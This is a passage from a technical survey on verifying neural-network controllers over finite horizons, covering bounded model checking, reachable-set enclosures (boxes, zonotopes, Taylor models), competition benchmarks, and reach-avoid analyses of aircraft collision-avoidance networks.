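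### An environment with several responses

In the loops above, each state has one successor. Akintunde and colleagues also built a tool for plants with several possible responses. They tested it on two tasks, with horizons of up to ten periods and a one-hour limit per check.

The first was the frozen lake, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. An agent starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid of ice and has to reach the opposite corner. The other two corners are holes. Because the ice is slippery, the agent may move in the direction it chose or in either of the two directions at right angles to it. A network with 64 hidden neurons chooses the direction.

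The tool proved that the agent avoids the holes for ten periods, no matter how it slips. Because the grid has only nine tiles, eight periods are a completeness threshold, so this bounded proof also shows that the agent avoids the holes for any number of periods.

The agent failed the other requirement, to reach the goal at a given period on every run. The network may not be the cause. In the usual version of the game, an agent that walks into the edge stays where it is. Two of the four directions from the starting corner lead off the grid, and the three possible moves for any action always include at least one of them. Any agent could therefore stay in the corner indefinitely, whatever actions it chooses.

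The second task was VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. It issues one of nine advisories every second and has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, with 100 hidden neurons each. Ten periods can involve up to 9,000 ReLUs, but the tool omits any network whose advisory the current bounds rule out. A state is unsafe when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically. The requirement for a given k covers only the state after exactly k periods, so verifying safety throughout ten periods takes ten checks.

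At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stayed outside the unsafe band for all ten periods. At high rates of descent, it entered the band for some periods and then recovered. For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tool produced a run in which the system advises a climb three times, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity each time, and the other aircraft is 97.7 feet below after three seconds. It follows from these figures that the other aircraft was 129 feet below at the start.

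The fastest way to organise the search depended on the task. One can put all the environment's responses into a single large problem, or create a separate small problem for each sequence of responses. On the frozen lake, separate problems were much faster. The start is a single tile, so the tool could compute every later tile exactly along each sequence and rule out a fall without calling the solver. The single large problem needed bounds that covered three possible tiles, and it became significantly slower from six periods on. For the aircraft, the bounds stayed tight even after ten periods, and the single large problem was usually faster.

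These checks are not fully exact, for two reasons. First, when an advisory permits a range of accelerations, such as a quarter to a third of gravity, the model includes only three values from that range, so the proof does not cover a pilot who chooses another value. Second, the solver, Gurobi, computes with rounded numbers and by default accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶. Users can check a counterexample by recomputing it in fractions, but they have to trust the solver's arithmetic when it reports that the system is safe, because there is no single run to recompute.

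### Controllers for computer networks

Eliyahu and colleagues applied bounded model checking to three learned controllers: Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet; Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of the next four seconds of a video; and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to machines in a data centre. Their tool, whiRL, places k copies of the network side by side, adds conditions that link each copy's input to the previous copy's output, and passes the result to Marabou, a neural network verifier. They count states instead of periods, so k = 1 means a single execution of the network, before any feedback.

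Some of their requirements are that something good eventually happens, for instance that Aurora eventually raises its rate when the connection is excellent. A finite run normally cannot refute such a requirement, because the rate might still rise later. But if the run returns to an earlier state and the rate has not risen, it can repeat the same stretch forever, so the solver looks for such a cycle. A cycle of two or three states can refute a claim about unlimited time, but finding no cycle up to some k does not rule out longer cycles or runs that never repeat.

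For Aurora, a network of 48 neurons, the results were mixed:

- On an excellent connection, the solver found no cycle in which the sending rate stays constant, for k up to 10.
- It did find a cycle, already at k = 2, in which the rate never rises. The controller slows down to its minimum and stays there, although nothing is wrong with the connection.
- Under heavy packet loss, a single execution can leave the rate unchanged when it should fall.
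- The solver found no cycle in which the rate never falls under such loss, for k up to 8. At k = 9 and k = 10 it had no answer after 24 hours.

The last of these checks took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. At that rate of growth, a computer ten times as fast could check perhaps one or two more periods in the same time.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. Pensieve has 384 neurons, and the solver handled k = 8, or 3,072 neurons in all, in about an hour, while Aurora's unfinished check at k = 9 involved only 432. The solver proved that Pensieve does not stay at high resolutions throughout when downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty. But for every k from 2 to 8, it found a video that Pensieve streams at the lowest resolution after a first segment that was already downloaded, although the connection could support a higher resolution.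 Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the reward used in training, which penalised interruptions heavily and gave too little incentive to use spare capacity.

All four checks of DeepRM finished within seconds at k = 1, and three produced counterexamples. The requirement that held is listed in the results section as the first, but its description there matches the second, that a large job gets scheduled when all resources are free. With k = 1, these checks cover only the network and not the loop.

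Eliyahu and colleagues advise readers to treat the failures with caution. They retrained Aurora with ReLUs in place of tanh and made Pensieve and DeepRM always pick the highest-scoring action, whereas the originals choose at random according to the scores. Some of the real systems also have hand-written rules that override the network. More training did not help in their experiment, though. The two requirements that the finished Aurora network satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the other two never held.

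These experiments ran on solvers that are at least about five years old, so their running times are outdated, but horizons have changed less. In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still used 10 to 50 steps, and their method can end without a verdict. A more direct way to get past the step limit is to combine unrolling with induction, as *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did for Aurora and Pensieve.

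### Choosing k

Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time and resources permit. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but the final k then depends on the solver's speed. The Aurora check stopped at k = 8 because k = 9 took too long, and eight states is not a natural limit for Internet traffic. For Pensieve, k corresponds to the length of a video, which is finite. With k = 8, the check covers a 36-second video, whereas a two-hour film has 1,800 segments.

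In one industrial example, engineers tried to derive k from the system itself. In *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) verified the part of a vehicle control system that decides which backup takes over when components fail. This part uses hand-written rules rather than a neural network, but the problem of choosing k is the same. The rules had to activate the correct operating mode in time after any single failure and any pair of failures. With 42 possible failures, and with different orders counted separately, that made 42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 cases. An exhaustive check without a horizon ran out of memory in some cases and ran for hours in others.

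Fritzsch and colleagues knew that the system's diameter would be a safe choice for k, but it was too hard to compute, so they based k on the vehicle's timing. Each step of the model represents 10 milliseconds, and the system needs 15 steps to start up. After startup, they allowed time for failures to occur, then enough steps for the system to change its operating mode and settle again, and they set k to 70. Checking each requirement took less than 15 minutes, and all 1,806 cases took about 30 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores.

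With k = 10, every check would have ended during start-up, so a requirement about failures in normal operation would have passed in all 1,806 cases without being tested. Even 70 steps cover only 0.7 seconds of driving, including 0.15 seconds of start-up. Applying the result to a failure two hours into a journey means assuming that the system has settled by then and reacts as it would have just after starting. If the rules contain a counter that takes 100 steps to fill, that assumption is wrong, and a 70-step check cannot reveal this. Fritzsch and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may make the results unsound, and suggest using much higher bounds or estimating the diameter.

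An engineer can look for such counters in the specification of hand-written rules, but a trained network has no specification that lists its delays. Engineers therefore usually rely on simulations to claim that the loop has settled. The pendulum controller would have looked settled in a 50-period simulation.

A horizon can also end before the dangerous moment. In the VerticalCAS run with the initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation. They enter the unsafe band after three seconds, with 22 seconds left, so this violation is not a collision. Ten periods end with 15 seconds left. With the same starting distance, the aircraft that stayed outside the band for all ten periods could still enter it afterwards and be inside it when they lose horizontal separation. A collision check would have to cover at least 25 periods.

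## Enclosing the reachable states one control period at a time

Exact checks slow down because every period adds on-off patterns or cuts the reachable set into more pieces. Most tools avoid this by computing one simply shaped enclosure for each control period, so the work per period stays roughly constant. But the enclosure also contains states that no run reaches, and these go into the next period's computation along with the reachable ones. Whether a proof succeeds depends mostly on how fast this surplus grows.

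### One period of the computation

The safe loop from the worked example is small enough to enclose by hand. Its plant is x′ = 1.1x + u, its network is u = −0.2 ReLU(x) + 0.2 ReLU(−x), and x lies in [−1, 1] at the start of the period.

The tool begins by bounding the network. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line αz, whatever slope α one picks between 0 and 1. With α = 1 for both neurons, replacing each ReLU by its lines gives

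−0.3x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.3x + 0.1.

Adding the plant's 1.1x puts x′ between 0.8x − 0.1 and 0.8x + 0.1, and therefore in [−0.9, 0.9], which is exactly the set the loop reaches. The earlier method, which recorded only separate ranges for x and u, gave [−1.3, 1.3].

The slope α strongly affects the size of the enclosure. With α = 0.5 the result is [−1, 1], so the enclosure stays the same size from period to period. With α = 0 it is [−1.1, 1.1], and the enclosure grows by a tenth each period until it overlaps the unsafe set in period eight. All three enclosures are sound. Because any slope gives a valid bound, a tool can search for good slopes by gradient descent and stop at any time. Akinwande and colleagues use 50 gradient descent steps for their bounds on the plant's equations.

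The same method works for larger networks, one layer at a time. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains, multiplying by weights and adding constants introduces no error, so all the looseness comes from the activation functions. A ReLU adds looseness only if its input range includes both positive and negative values.

The interval [−0.9, 0.9] covers the next sample but not the time before it. To cover that too, the tool guesses a bound on |x| for the whole period and checks it. The worked example matches the continuous plant dx/dt = 0.0953x + 0.953u with a control period of 1, and u stays between −0.2 and 0.2. If the guess is 1.3, x changes at a rate of at most 0.0953 × 1.3 + 0.953 × 0.2 = 0.3145, so |x| could reach 1 + 0.3145 = 1.3145. This exceeds the guess, so the check fails. With a guess of 1.4, the rate is at most 0.324 and |x| is at most 1.324. As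 long as |x| is below 1.4, it is also below 1.33, so it can never reach 1.4 and the guess is correct.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* describes DiffReach, a tool that combines these parts. At each sample, it bounds the network once. It then divides the control period into shorter steps and encloses the plant's motion over each one, using the same guess-and-check method and enlarging the guess whenever the check fails. The command enters the plant's equations as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero, which keeps it constant and preserves the record of how it depends on the state. The enclosure at the end of the last short step becomes the input for the next control period.

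### Boxes that grow while the state shrinks

The simplest enclosure is a box, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Boxes take little computation, but they cannot represent dependencies between variables.

In an example loop with two state variables, x and y, the plant and controller together rotate the state by 45 degrees around the origin each period and multiply its distance from the origin by 0.8. Every run spirals in towards the origin. The initial set is the square with both variables in [−1, 1], and a state is unsafe when either variable has a magnitude of at least 2.

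After one period, the square is smaller and stands on one corner. Its corners lie on the axes at a distance of 0.8 × √2 = 1.131, so the smallest box around it has a half-width of 1.131. The next period starts from this box, including four corner regions that no run reaches, and again multiplies the half-width by 1.131. The box overlaps the unsafe set in the sixth period. After ten periods its half-width is 3.4, while the distance from the origin to the farthest reachable state has fallen from 1.41 to 0.15. The true set is then an upright square again, with a half-width of 0.107, so the box is 32 times too wide. This ratio grows by a factor of √2 each period, and researchers call the excess wrapping error.

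A regular octagon centred on the origin avoids this problem. It looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees, so once it has shrunk it fits inside the original. The octagon with |x| and |y| at most 1.414 and |x + y| and |x − y| at most 2 contains the initial square and no unsafe state, so it proves this loop safe for all time. Enclosures that close on themselves use the same idea. The shrunken octagon would fit at any angle, because its corners are at 0.8 of their original distance from the origin and no point on the original boundary is closer than 0.924 of that distance. The nearest points on a square's boundary are at only 0.707 of the corner distance, which is why the box fails.

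### Zonotopes and Taylor models

Tools can't usually rely on someone finding the right octagon, so they use shapes that turn with the state. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_m, called generators. It contains every point

c + s₁g₁ + … + s_m g_m, with each s between −1 and 1.

The initial square has its centre at the origin and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so the tool only has to apply the map to the centre and to each generator, and this introduces no wrapping error. After one period of the rotating loop the generators are (0.566, 0.566) and (−0.566, 0.566), and after ten they are (0, 0.107) and (−0.107, 0).

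The wrapping error comes back when the loop includes a disturbance or a non-linear function, because each period then adds new generators, and the tool merges the smallest ones into a box to keep the list short. The box encloses only a small part of the set. The user sets the order, which is the number of generators to keep per state variable, and it is delicate to set. On the cruise control benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues had to run CORA at a lower order than in the competition, because the competition value made it crash partway through.

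Zonotopes also have flat sides, while non-linear plants bend the reachable set. Suppose the reachable states are (z, z²), with z anywhere in [−1, 1]. They form a curve with no area, but the smallest zonotope around it is the full box [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. A Taylor model stores the set as polynomials in the initial state plus an interval for the remaining error. Here the polynomials are z and z², and the error interval is zero.

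The polynomials become large when there are many state variables. DiffReach therefore keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, the quadratic terms that multiply a state variable by time. Storage then grows with the square of the number of variables, rather than with the cube as it would for a full quadratic model. For 72 variables, the square is about 5,000 and the cube is about 370,000.

The best-known tools combine these shapes in different ways:

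- CORA uses zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the coefficients s and can therefore be curved.
- JuliaReach encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models and the network's output with zonotopes.
- NNV uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but let the coefficients satisfy any system of linear inequalities. It can therefore cut a set exactly where a ReLU switches on.
- POLAR and its successor POLAR-Express carry Taylor models through the network as well as the plant.
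- Verisig turns the network into part of the plant. The sigmoid function σ, a common alternative to ReLU, satisfies the differential equation dσ/dz = σ(1 − σ), so a tool built for differential equations can process the neurons too.

Passing sets between the network and the plant can also lose information. According to *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, earlier tools that combine Taylor models with linear bounds on the network typically convert the Taylor model to a box before each run of the network, which discards the dependence between variables. DiffReach requires the upper and lower bounds on each command to have the same slope, as in the bounds −0.3x ± 0.1 above. Such a pair is already a linear Taylor model, so DiffReach doesn't need to convert it to a box.

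CLIPPER, a program by Akinwande and colleagues, normally computes one box per period. When a box is too large to prove the requirement, CLIPPER bounds the state in that period by linear functions of the initial state and all the disturbances so far. For the rotating loop, this would give the exact half-width of 0.107 after ten periods. On non-linear plants, the linear bounds will be loose if the boxes have already grown large, because the boxes determine the range over which CLIPPER has to bound each non-linear function.

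### Splitting the set

Another remedy is to split the initial set into pieces and enclose each one separately. If every piece is safe, so is the whole set. Smaller pieces have tighter bounds because a curve is closer to a straight line over a short stretch, and because fewer ReLUs have inputs of both signs. In one DiffReach test, splitting the set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the enclosure from 91.9 to 27.6. The computing time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds because a graphics processor handled the pieces in parallel.

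However, splitting reduces the size of the error without changing its rate of growth. When boxes enclose the states of the rotating loop, their half-width grows by a factor of 1,646 over 60 periods. Keeping every box clear of the unsafe set for that long requires 823 pieces along each side of the square, or about 677,000 in total, and every ten further periods multiply the total by about 12. The number of pieces also grows with the number of variables. Halving the range of each variable once gives 4,096 pieces for a plant with 12 variables, which a graphics processor can handle, but 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, for a plant with 72.

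Tools therefore choose which variables to split, and CLIPPER also chooses when to split them. It can split the set partway through a run, when a large error first appears, and continue with each piece. In a test on two benchmarks with an equal number of pieces, this made the final enclosure 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, and took 25 and 15 percent longer, respectively.

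CLIPPER can also split on whether a single neuron is active, as the exact solvers do, but it never did so on the competition benchmarks. On the unicycle benchmark, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons had inputs of both signs in the first pass. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that most of the error there comes from the plant. So for controllers of this size, a better enclosure of the plant's motion would help more than a better network verifier.

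### What the tools can prove

The yearly competition has recorded steady progress. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reports speed-ups of up to tenfold over the previous year, for example with JuliaReach and NNV on TORA, a cart stabilised by a rotating weight. In 2026 the participants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach.

Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on the 2025 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the plant with linear bounds on the network, and immrax uses boxes. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify replace the non-linear plant with piecewise-linear bounds and pass the result to a mixed-integer solver. All six tools analysed the same Euler models on one desktop computer, so the times below are comparable but are not the official competition results. The table covers seven tasks for which random sampling found no violation.

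| Benchmark | State variables | Control period | Horizon | Periods | Tools with a proof, and seconds taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 | CLIPPER 0.5; immrax 10.0; OvertPoly 12.0; CORA 60.4; OVERTVerify 111.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.2 s | 10 s | 50 | CORA 13.3; CLIPPER 79.1; OvertPoly 3,941; OVERTVerify 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 0.1 s | 3 s | 30 | CROWN-Reach 2.4; CLIPPER 3.5; immrax 20.0 |
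| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 0.2 s | 6 s | 30 | CORA 265.1; CLIPPER 865.1 |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 0.2 s | 6 s | 30 | CORA 7.4; CLIPPER 105.5 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 | none |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s | 40 s | 40 | none |

CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and on both navigation tasks, where the vehicle's changing heading rotates the reachable set. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping error is the likely reason, since CLIPPER stores sets as boxes and CORA stores them as zonotopes. CLIPPER does better on attitude control, which CORA could not verify. They attribute this to the computation CORA's sets require, which grows with the number of state variables and the size of the network.

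The two navigation tasks have the same plant, initial set and requirement, and differ only in how the network was trained. The second network was trained adversarially, on deliberately perturbed inputs, so that small input changes affect its output less. CORA needed 36 times less computing time for the second network than for the first, and CLIPPER 8 times less. If the controller can be retrained, doing so may help more than using a faster tool.

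The size of the initial set also matters, perhaps as much as the number of periods. The unicycle starts in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading and speed known to within 0.01, so the proof covers very few of the states a car might start in. The docking spacecraft starts anywhere in a square 36 units wide, and no tool could prove its requirement, although its plant is linear. A linear map adds no error to a zonotope, so CORA's difficulty probably comes from bounding the network over such a large set. Cruise control starts with 20 units of uncertainty in the position of the car ahead and is still easy to verify, but its equations are nearly linear and its network is small.

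The other five tasks are less informative. In four of them, the requirement does not appear to hold in the Euler model, so the tools could only compute enclosures. Two of these four involve the TORA cart with a control period of half a second. Without control, the real cart oscillates with constant amplitude, but each half-second Euler step increases the amplitude by 12 percent, roughly tripling it over ten periods. The requirement may therefore fail only because of the Euler approximation.

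The fifth is a TORA task for which Akinwande and colleagues report proofs by five tools. They list a step of one second and require every variable to stay between −2 and 2. With those values, a cart that starts at position 0.65 with velocity −0.65 falls below −2.3 at the third step whatever the controller does, because the controller can change the velocity by at most 0.1 per step. Either the proofs use a different step length from the one listed, or they are wrong.

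On the unicycle, immrax and CROWN-Reach were inconclusive, but four other tools proved the same requirement for the same equations, so their failure was not evidence that the loop violates it. On the quadrotor, sampling found no violation and no tool found a proof, so these results do not show whether the requirement holds for every initial state. An engineer in that position can look for a counterexample, split the set further, try another shape, or retrain the network, but if all of these fail, it remains unknown whether the loop is safe.

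### Longer runs and larger plants

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* reports runs with many more variables. One model has 72 state variables and describes six quadrotors attached to the centre of their formation by virtual springs. DiffReach enclosed two seconds of flight (100 steps of 0.02 seconds) in 0.2 seconds of computing. The enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of positions reached in 100,000 simulated runs from random starting points. Since simulation misses some reachable states, the true excess is somewhat smaller.

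A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder to enclose tightly. Over 100 steps of 0.01 seconds, the enclosure of the hand's position was 1.75 times as wide as the simulated range in one direction and 1.96 times as wide in the other. With 512 pieces, these ratios fell to 1.53 and 1.44, and the computation still took less than 0.4 seconds.

These figures measure how tight the enclosures are, and neither test included an unsafe set. The tests also cover only one or two seconds, which is enough for DiffReach's main purpose of helping a robot choose its next actions. The robot repeats the computation several times per second from a newly measured state, but these short computations do not prove in advance that it will always find a safe action.

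The same researchers also tested longer runs of a single quadrotor with a network controller. The median ratio of the enclosure's volume to the volume covered by simulated runs was 1.9 at the original horizon and 18.6 at five times that horizon. The second figure understates how loose the enclosures became, because it leaves out the 42 percent of runs in which the enclosure had become infinitely large. An infinitely large enclosure is still sound, since it contains every reachable state, but it can't be used to prove anything. Splitting the quadrotor's three orientation angles into eight pieces in total lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24 percent.

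The researchers also trained networks to be easier to enclose. They added a penalty for larger enclosures to the training objective. They also lengthened the horizon gradually, because starting with a long horizon produced enclosures too large to learn from. The resulting enclosures were much tighter, and the networks performed only slightly worse at their tasks.

The quadrotor results support the claim in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that performance degrades rapidly with the horizon. The competition table is weaker evidence because the organisers chose its longest horizon, 50 periods, and a tool that verifies cruise control for 50 periods in half a second could probably handle more. How many more depends on whether the enclosure shrinks with the reachable set, as in the worked example with α = 1, or grows regardless,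 as the boxes around the rotating loop do.

### Why faster controllers are harder to verify

A shorter control period requires more steps, and each step adds error, so the enclosure gets looser even if the motion stays the same. Suppose the rotating loop turns steadily by 45 degrees per second and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per second. After ten seconds, the enclosure's half-width is 3.4 with one box per second, 22.6 with two, and 154 with ten. The true half-width is 0.107 in every case.

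An emergency braking system shows the same effect in a different kind of analysis. Akinwande and colleagues describe work by Cai, Fan and Bak on a car that approaches a stopped obstacle and reads its distance from camera images 20 times per second. Cai, Fan and Bak divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Their method analyses up to three control steps at once and then rounds the result outwards to whole cells. It left 3,868 cells, or 39 percent, neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe.

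The size of the cells suggests why. Each cell spans 0.3 metres per second, but a car braking at 5 metres per second squared loses only 0.25 metres per second in one control step. After rounding, the enclosure still includes the cell the car started in, so in the model the car might never slow down. Over three steps the car loses 0.75 metres per second, enough to leave the cell, but even three steps are too few when the network brakes more gently. At one control step per second, the car would cross more than 16 cells in a single step.

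Akinwande and colleagues use three methods to settle the remaining cells. In one, CLIPPER passes its boxes directly from one step to the next, without rounding them to the grid, until the car has certainly stopped. Another leaves out the network, because for some cells drag alone would stop the car before the obstacle. Their experiments on this system took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

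ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues remove the control period from the analysis by treating the controller as acting continuously, which is the limit of ever faster sampling. A method that bounds the network once per period would then need infinitely many steps. They instead replace the network, in each small region of the state space, with a linear formula plus an error range that covers the difference. The plant and controller then form an ordinary differential equation with a disturbance, and an existing tool can enclose its solutions in steps of any convenient length.

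The region is hard to choose because the linear formula has to be valid wherever the state goes during a step, but finding out where it goes requires the formula. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore guess the region first, much like the guess for the motion between samples. They simulate some runs from a cell of the grid, draw a region around them and enlarge it by a safety margin. Then they fit the formula, bound its error and use CORA to enclose the motion. If the enclosure extends outside the region, they enlarge the region and start again.

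They applied this to an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and steers by camera images, which earlier work had analysed with one command per second. The aircraft had to stay on the runway and move towards the centre line. They call the area they could verify promising, and report that bounding the error of the linear formulas was hard with existing network verifiers. Because the grid has finitely many cells, they can also follow the possible transitions between cells until no new cell appears, so the analysis doesn't need a fixed time horizon.

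Digital controllers do not act continuously, so the result does not directly apply to the real aircraft. A controller that runs 20 times per second uses measurements up to 0.05 seconds old, and the aircraft rolls 25 centimetres in that time. An additional disturbance in the model could account for this delay. At one command per second, the aircraft rolls 5 metres between measurements, and a disturbance large enough to account for that would probably make the proof fail.

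## Missions that end, and the aircraft collision avoidance studies

An enclosure that stays tight for only twenty or thirty periods is still good enough if the controller's mission is over by then. For such a mission, a finite proof can settle safety completely, but it has to show two things about every run: that the loop enters a target set within N periods (arrival), and that it meets no unsafe state on the way (avoidance). Together they form a reach-avoid claim. With G for the target set, the claim is that every run has a time t* ≤ NT such that

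x(t*) ∈ G, and x(t) ∉ B for every t in [0, t*].

Whatever happens after t* doesn't count.

### Runs that finish at different times

The state of the loop x′ = 1.02x grows without limit, but the loop can still satisfy a reach-avoid claim. Suppose x starts in [0.5, 1], a state is unsafe when |x| is at least 2, and the task ends when x is at least 1.5 but below 2. From any state below 1.5, the next state is below 1.53, so no run can skip the target. The run from 1 reaches the target at period 21, and the slowest run, from 0.5, reaches it at period 56, so a horizon of 56 periods covers every mission.

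A system that always avoids unsafe states may still never reach its goal. If the initial set also contains 0, the run from 0 stays there forever, so it remains safe but never finishes. If the initial set contains every number greater than 0 and up to 1, every run finishes, but runs that start closer to 0 take longer, and no single N is large enough for all of them. Lyapunov functions, which a later section explains, can prove that every run reaches the goal without giving a limit on the number of steps.

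A tool that encloses all the runs together also has to split the interval [0.5, 1]. The interval's upper end stays twice its lower end as the interval grows, but the target's upper end is only 1.33 times its lower end, so the whole interval never fits inside the target. The piece [0.8, 1] lies inside the target at period 32, [0.63, 0.8] at period 44 and [0.5, 0.63] at period 56, and the tool can stop following each piece once it arrives.

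### An algorithm that checks both parts

The algorithm of Clavière and colleagues works this way. It stores the reachable set as a list of boxes, each paired with the command in force, and goes through four steps in every control period:

1. If the list has grown beyond a set limit, it merges the closest boxes that share a command.
2. For each box that is not entirely inside the target set, it encloses the plant's motion during the period and at its end.
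3. It bounds the network's outputs over the box and lists every command the controller could choose. A box that allows three commands becomes three entries in the new list.
4. If every box in the new list lies inside the target set, all runs have arrived and the algorithm stops.

The answer is "true" only if all runs terminate within the horizon and no enclosure touches the unsafe set. This proves that the loop is "safe until it terminates". If a loop is safe throughout the horizon but still running at the end, the answer is "false".

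The algorithm tests for arrival only at the sampling instants, so it can miss a run that enters and leaves the target within one period. Clavière and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it acceptable when the loop tends to stay in the target. A missed arrival can't make a positive answer wrong, because the algorithm keeps the run on its list and continues checking it for collisions.

### Two aircraft within 8,000 feet

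Clavière and colleagues applied the algorithm to ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to an unmanned aircraft (the ownship) when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Its designers computed a table that scores every possible advisory in every situation. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older flight computers, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate an early version of it in about 3 megabytes. Once a second, one of the networks selects an advisory, which is either to fly straight ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

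The study keeps both aircraft at the same altitude, so it uses only five of the 45 networks. As before, the ownship flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and the collision radius is 500 feet. The intruder flies in a straight line. A mission begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet of the ownship, the assumed range of the sensors, and ends when it leaves that range. The horizon is 20 control periods.

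Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet, and the intruder's possible headings on each arc into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, which gave 198,764 cells. When they could not prove a cell safe, they split it into eight parts, then split any unproved parts one more time. After about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, they had proved 90.3 percent of the initial states safe until termination. The share was around 75 percent where the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and between 85 and 100 percent elsewhere. They suggest the aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

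The other 9.7 percent may indicate weaknesses in the controller, as Clavière and colleagues suggest, but calculations from the study's own numbers point to other possible explanations.

Some initial states lead to a collision whatever the network does, so no controller limited to these turn rates could reach 100 percent. Each command takes effect one period late, so the ownship flies straight for the first second. If the intruder comes head-on from 8,000 feet and the ownship then turns at the full 3 degrees per second, the two still pass within about 485 feet of each other, which counts as a collision.

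Other encounters don't end within the horizon. A head-on intruder crosses the whole circle in about 12 seconds if neither aircraft turns. But when an intruder appears 60 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose, about a quarter of the headings in the study keep it in range for more than 20 seconds, and the slowest for about 45 seconds. The algorithm would return "false" for these encounters even if the aircraft never came close. The ownship may turn in some of them, which would change the times. Still, the pattern resembles the reported results, where coverage is lowest ahead on the left and right, so part of the missing 9.7 percent may be safe encounters that don't end in time. Running the analysis with a longer horizon would show how much.

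The study does not cover overtaking. If the intruder is straight ahead on the same heading, the gap closes at 100 feet per second, so without a manoeuvre the ownship needs 80 seconds to close the 8,000-foot gap. A 20-second horizon is too short to reach the end of that mission. The initial set also excludes this case, because it contains only headings that point into the circle. This intruder's heading points out of the circle, and it comes into range only because the ownship is faster.

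Ending the mission at the circle also assumes that the ownship won't meet the intruder again. This is true if both aircraft fly straight from then on, since the distance between them can't shrink once it has started to grow. But an ownship that turns back towards its route may meet the same intruder again. The proof covers this new encounter only if it starts from a proved initial state, with no turn in progress. If every possible restart met that condition, chaining the finite proofs would show that the aircraft is safe through any number of encounters. However, only 90.3 percent of the initial states were proved, so a new encounter may start from a state the proof doesn't cover.

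### Following cells forward

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, do not assume that the encounter ends. They built VerticalCAS, which Akintunde and colleagues also studied, and a counterpart for turns, HorizontalCAS. Both are open source and modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS counts down to the moment when the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The encounter can continue after the countdown reaches zero, because the intruder may then be flying in the same direction and at the same speed as the ownship, and the ownship must keep its vertical distance for as long as that lasts.

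The method divides the state space into cells and uses a network verifier to find which advisories the networks can give in each cell. It uses these advisories to compute which cells the aircraft could be in one second later. It then follows the transitions forward until a collision cell appears or the set of reachable cells stops changing. At every step, it also adds the cells at the edge of the sensor range, where a new intruder could appear at any time, so the analysis covers repeated encounters.

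For VerticalCAS, the method proved safety for all time using 653,600 cells and 5.5 hours of processor time for the network queries. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds after the countdown reached zero. The smallest vertical separation at zero was 390 feet; a separation of less than 100 feet counts as a collision. The proof still succeeded when the pilot's acceleration could differ by 5 feet per second squared from the expected value, but failed at 6.

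Collisions also became reachable in the model when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. The ownship can pass above the intruder while the pilot is still following an old advisory to climb, and the network then reverses its advice. This can happen repeatedly. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by blocking every reversal after the first.

Verifying HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 processor hours. The ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and the reachable set stopped changing after 115 seconds. The proved minimum separation is 1,046 feet, but only if the ownship turns exactly as advised and the intruder flies straight. Networks that Julian and Kochenderfer retrained to give more alerts remained provably safe with turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. When both aircraft flew at the same speed, the method could not prove safety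 because the enclosure included intruder positions closer than the intruder could actually reach.

This analysis covers only discrete instants, as Clavière and colleagues object, but that limitation matters little for HorizontalCAS. At these speeds, the distance between the aircraft changes by at most 385 feet per second, and every moment is within half a second of a sample. If the aircraft are 1,046 feet apart at the samples, they stay more than 850 feet apart in between.

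### Searching backwards from the unsafe states

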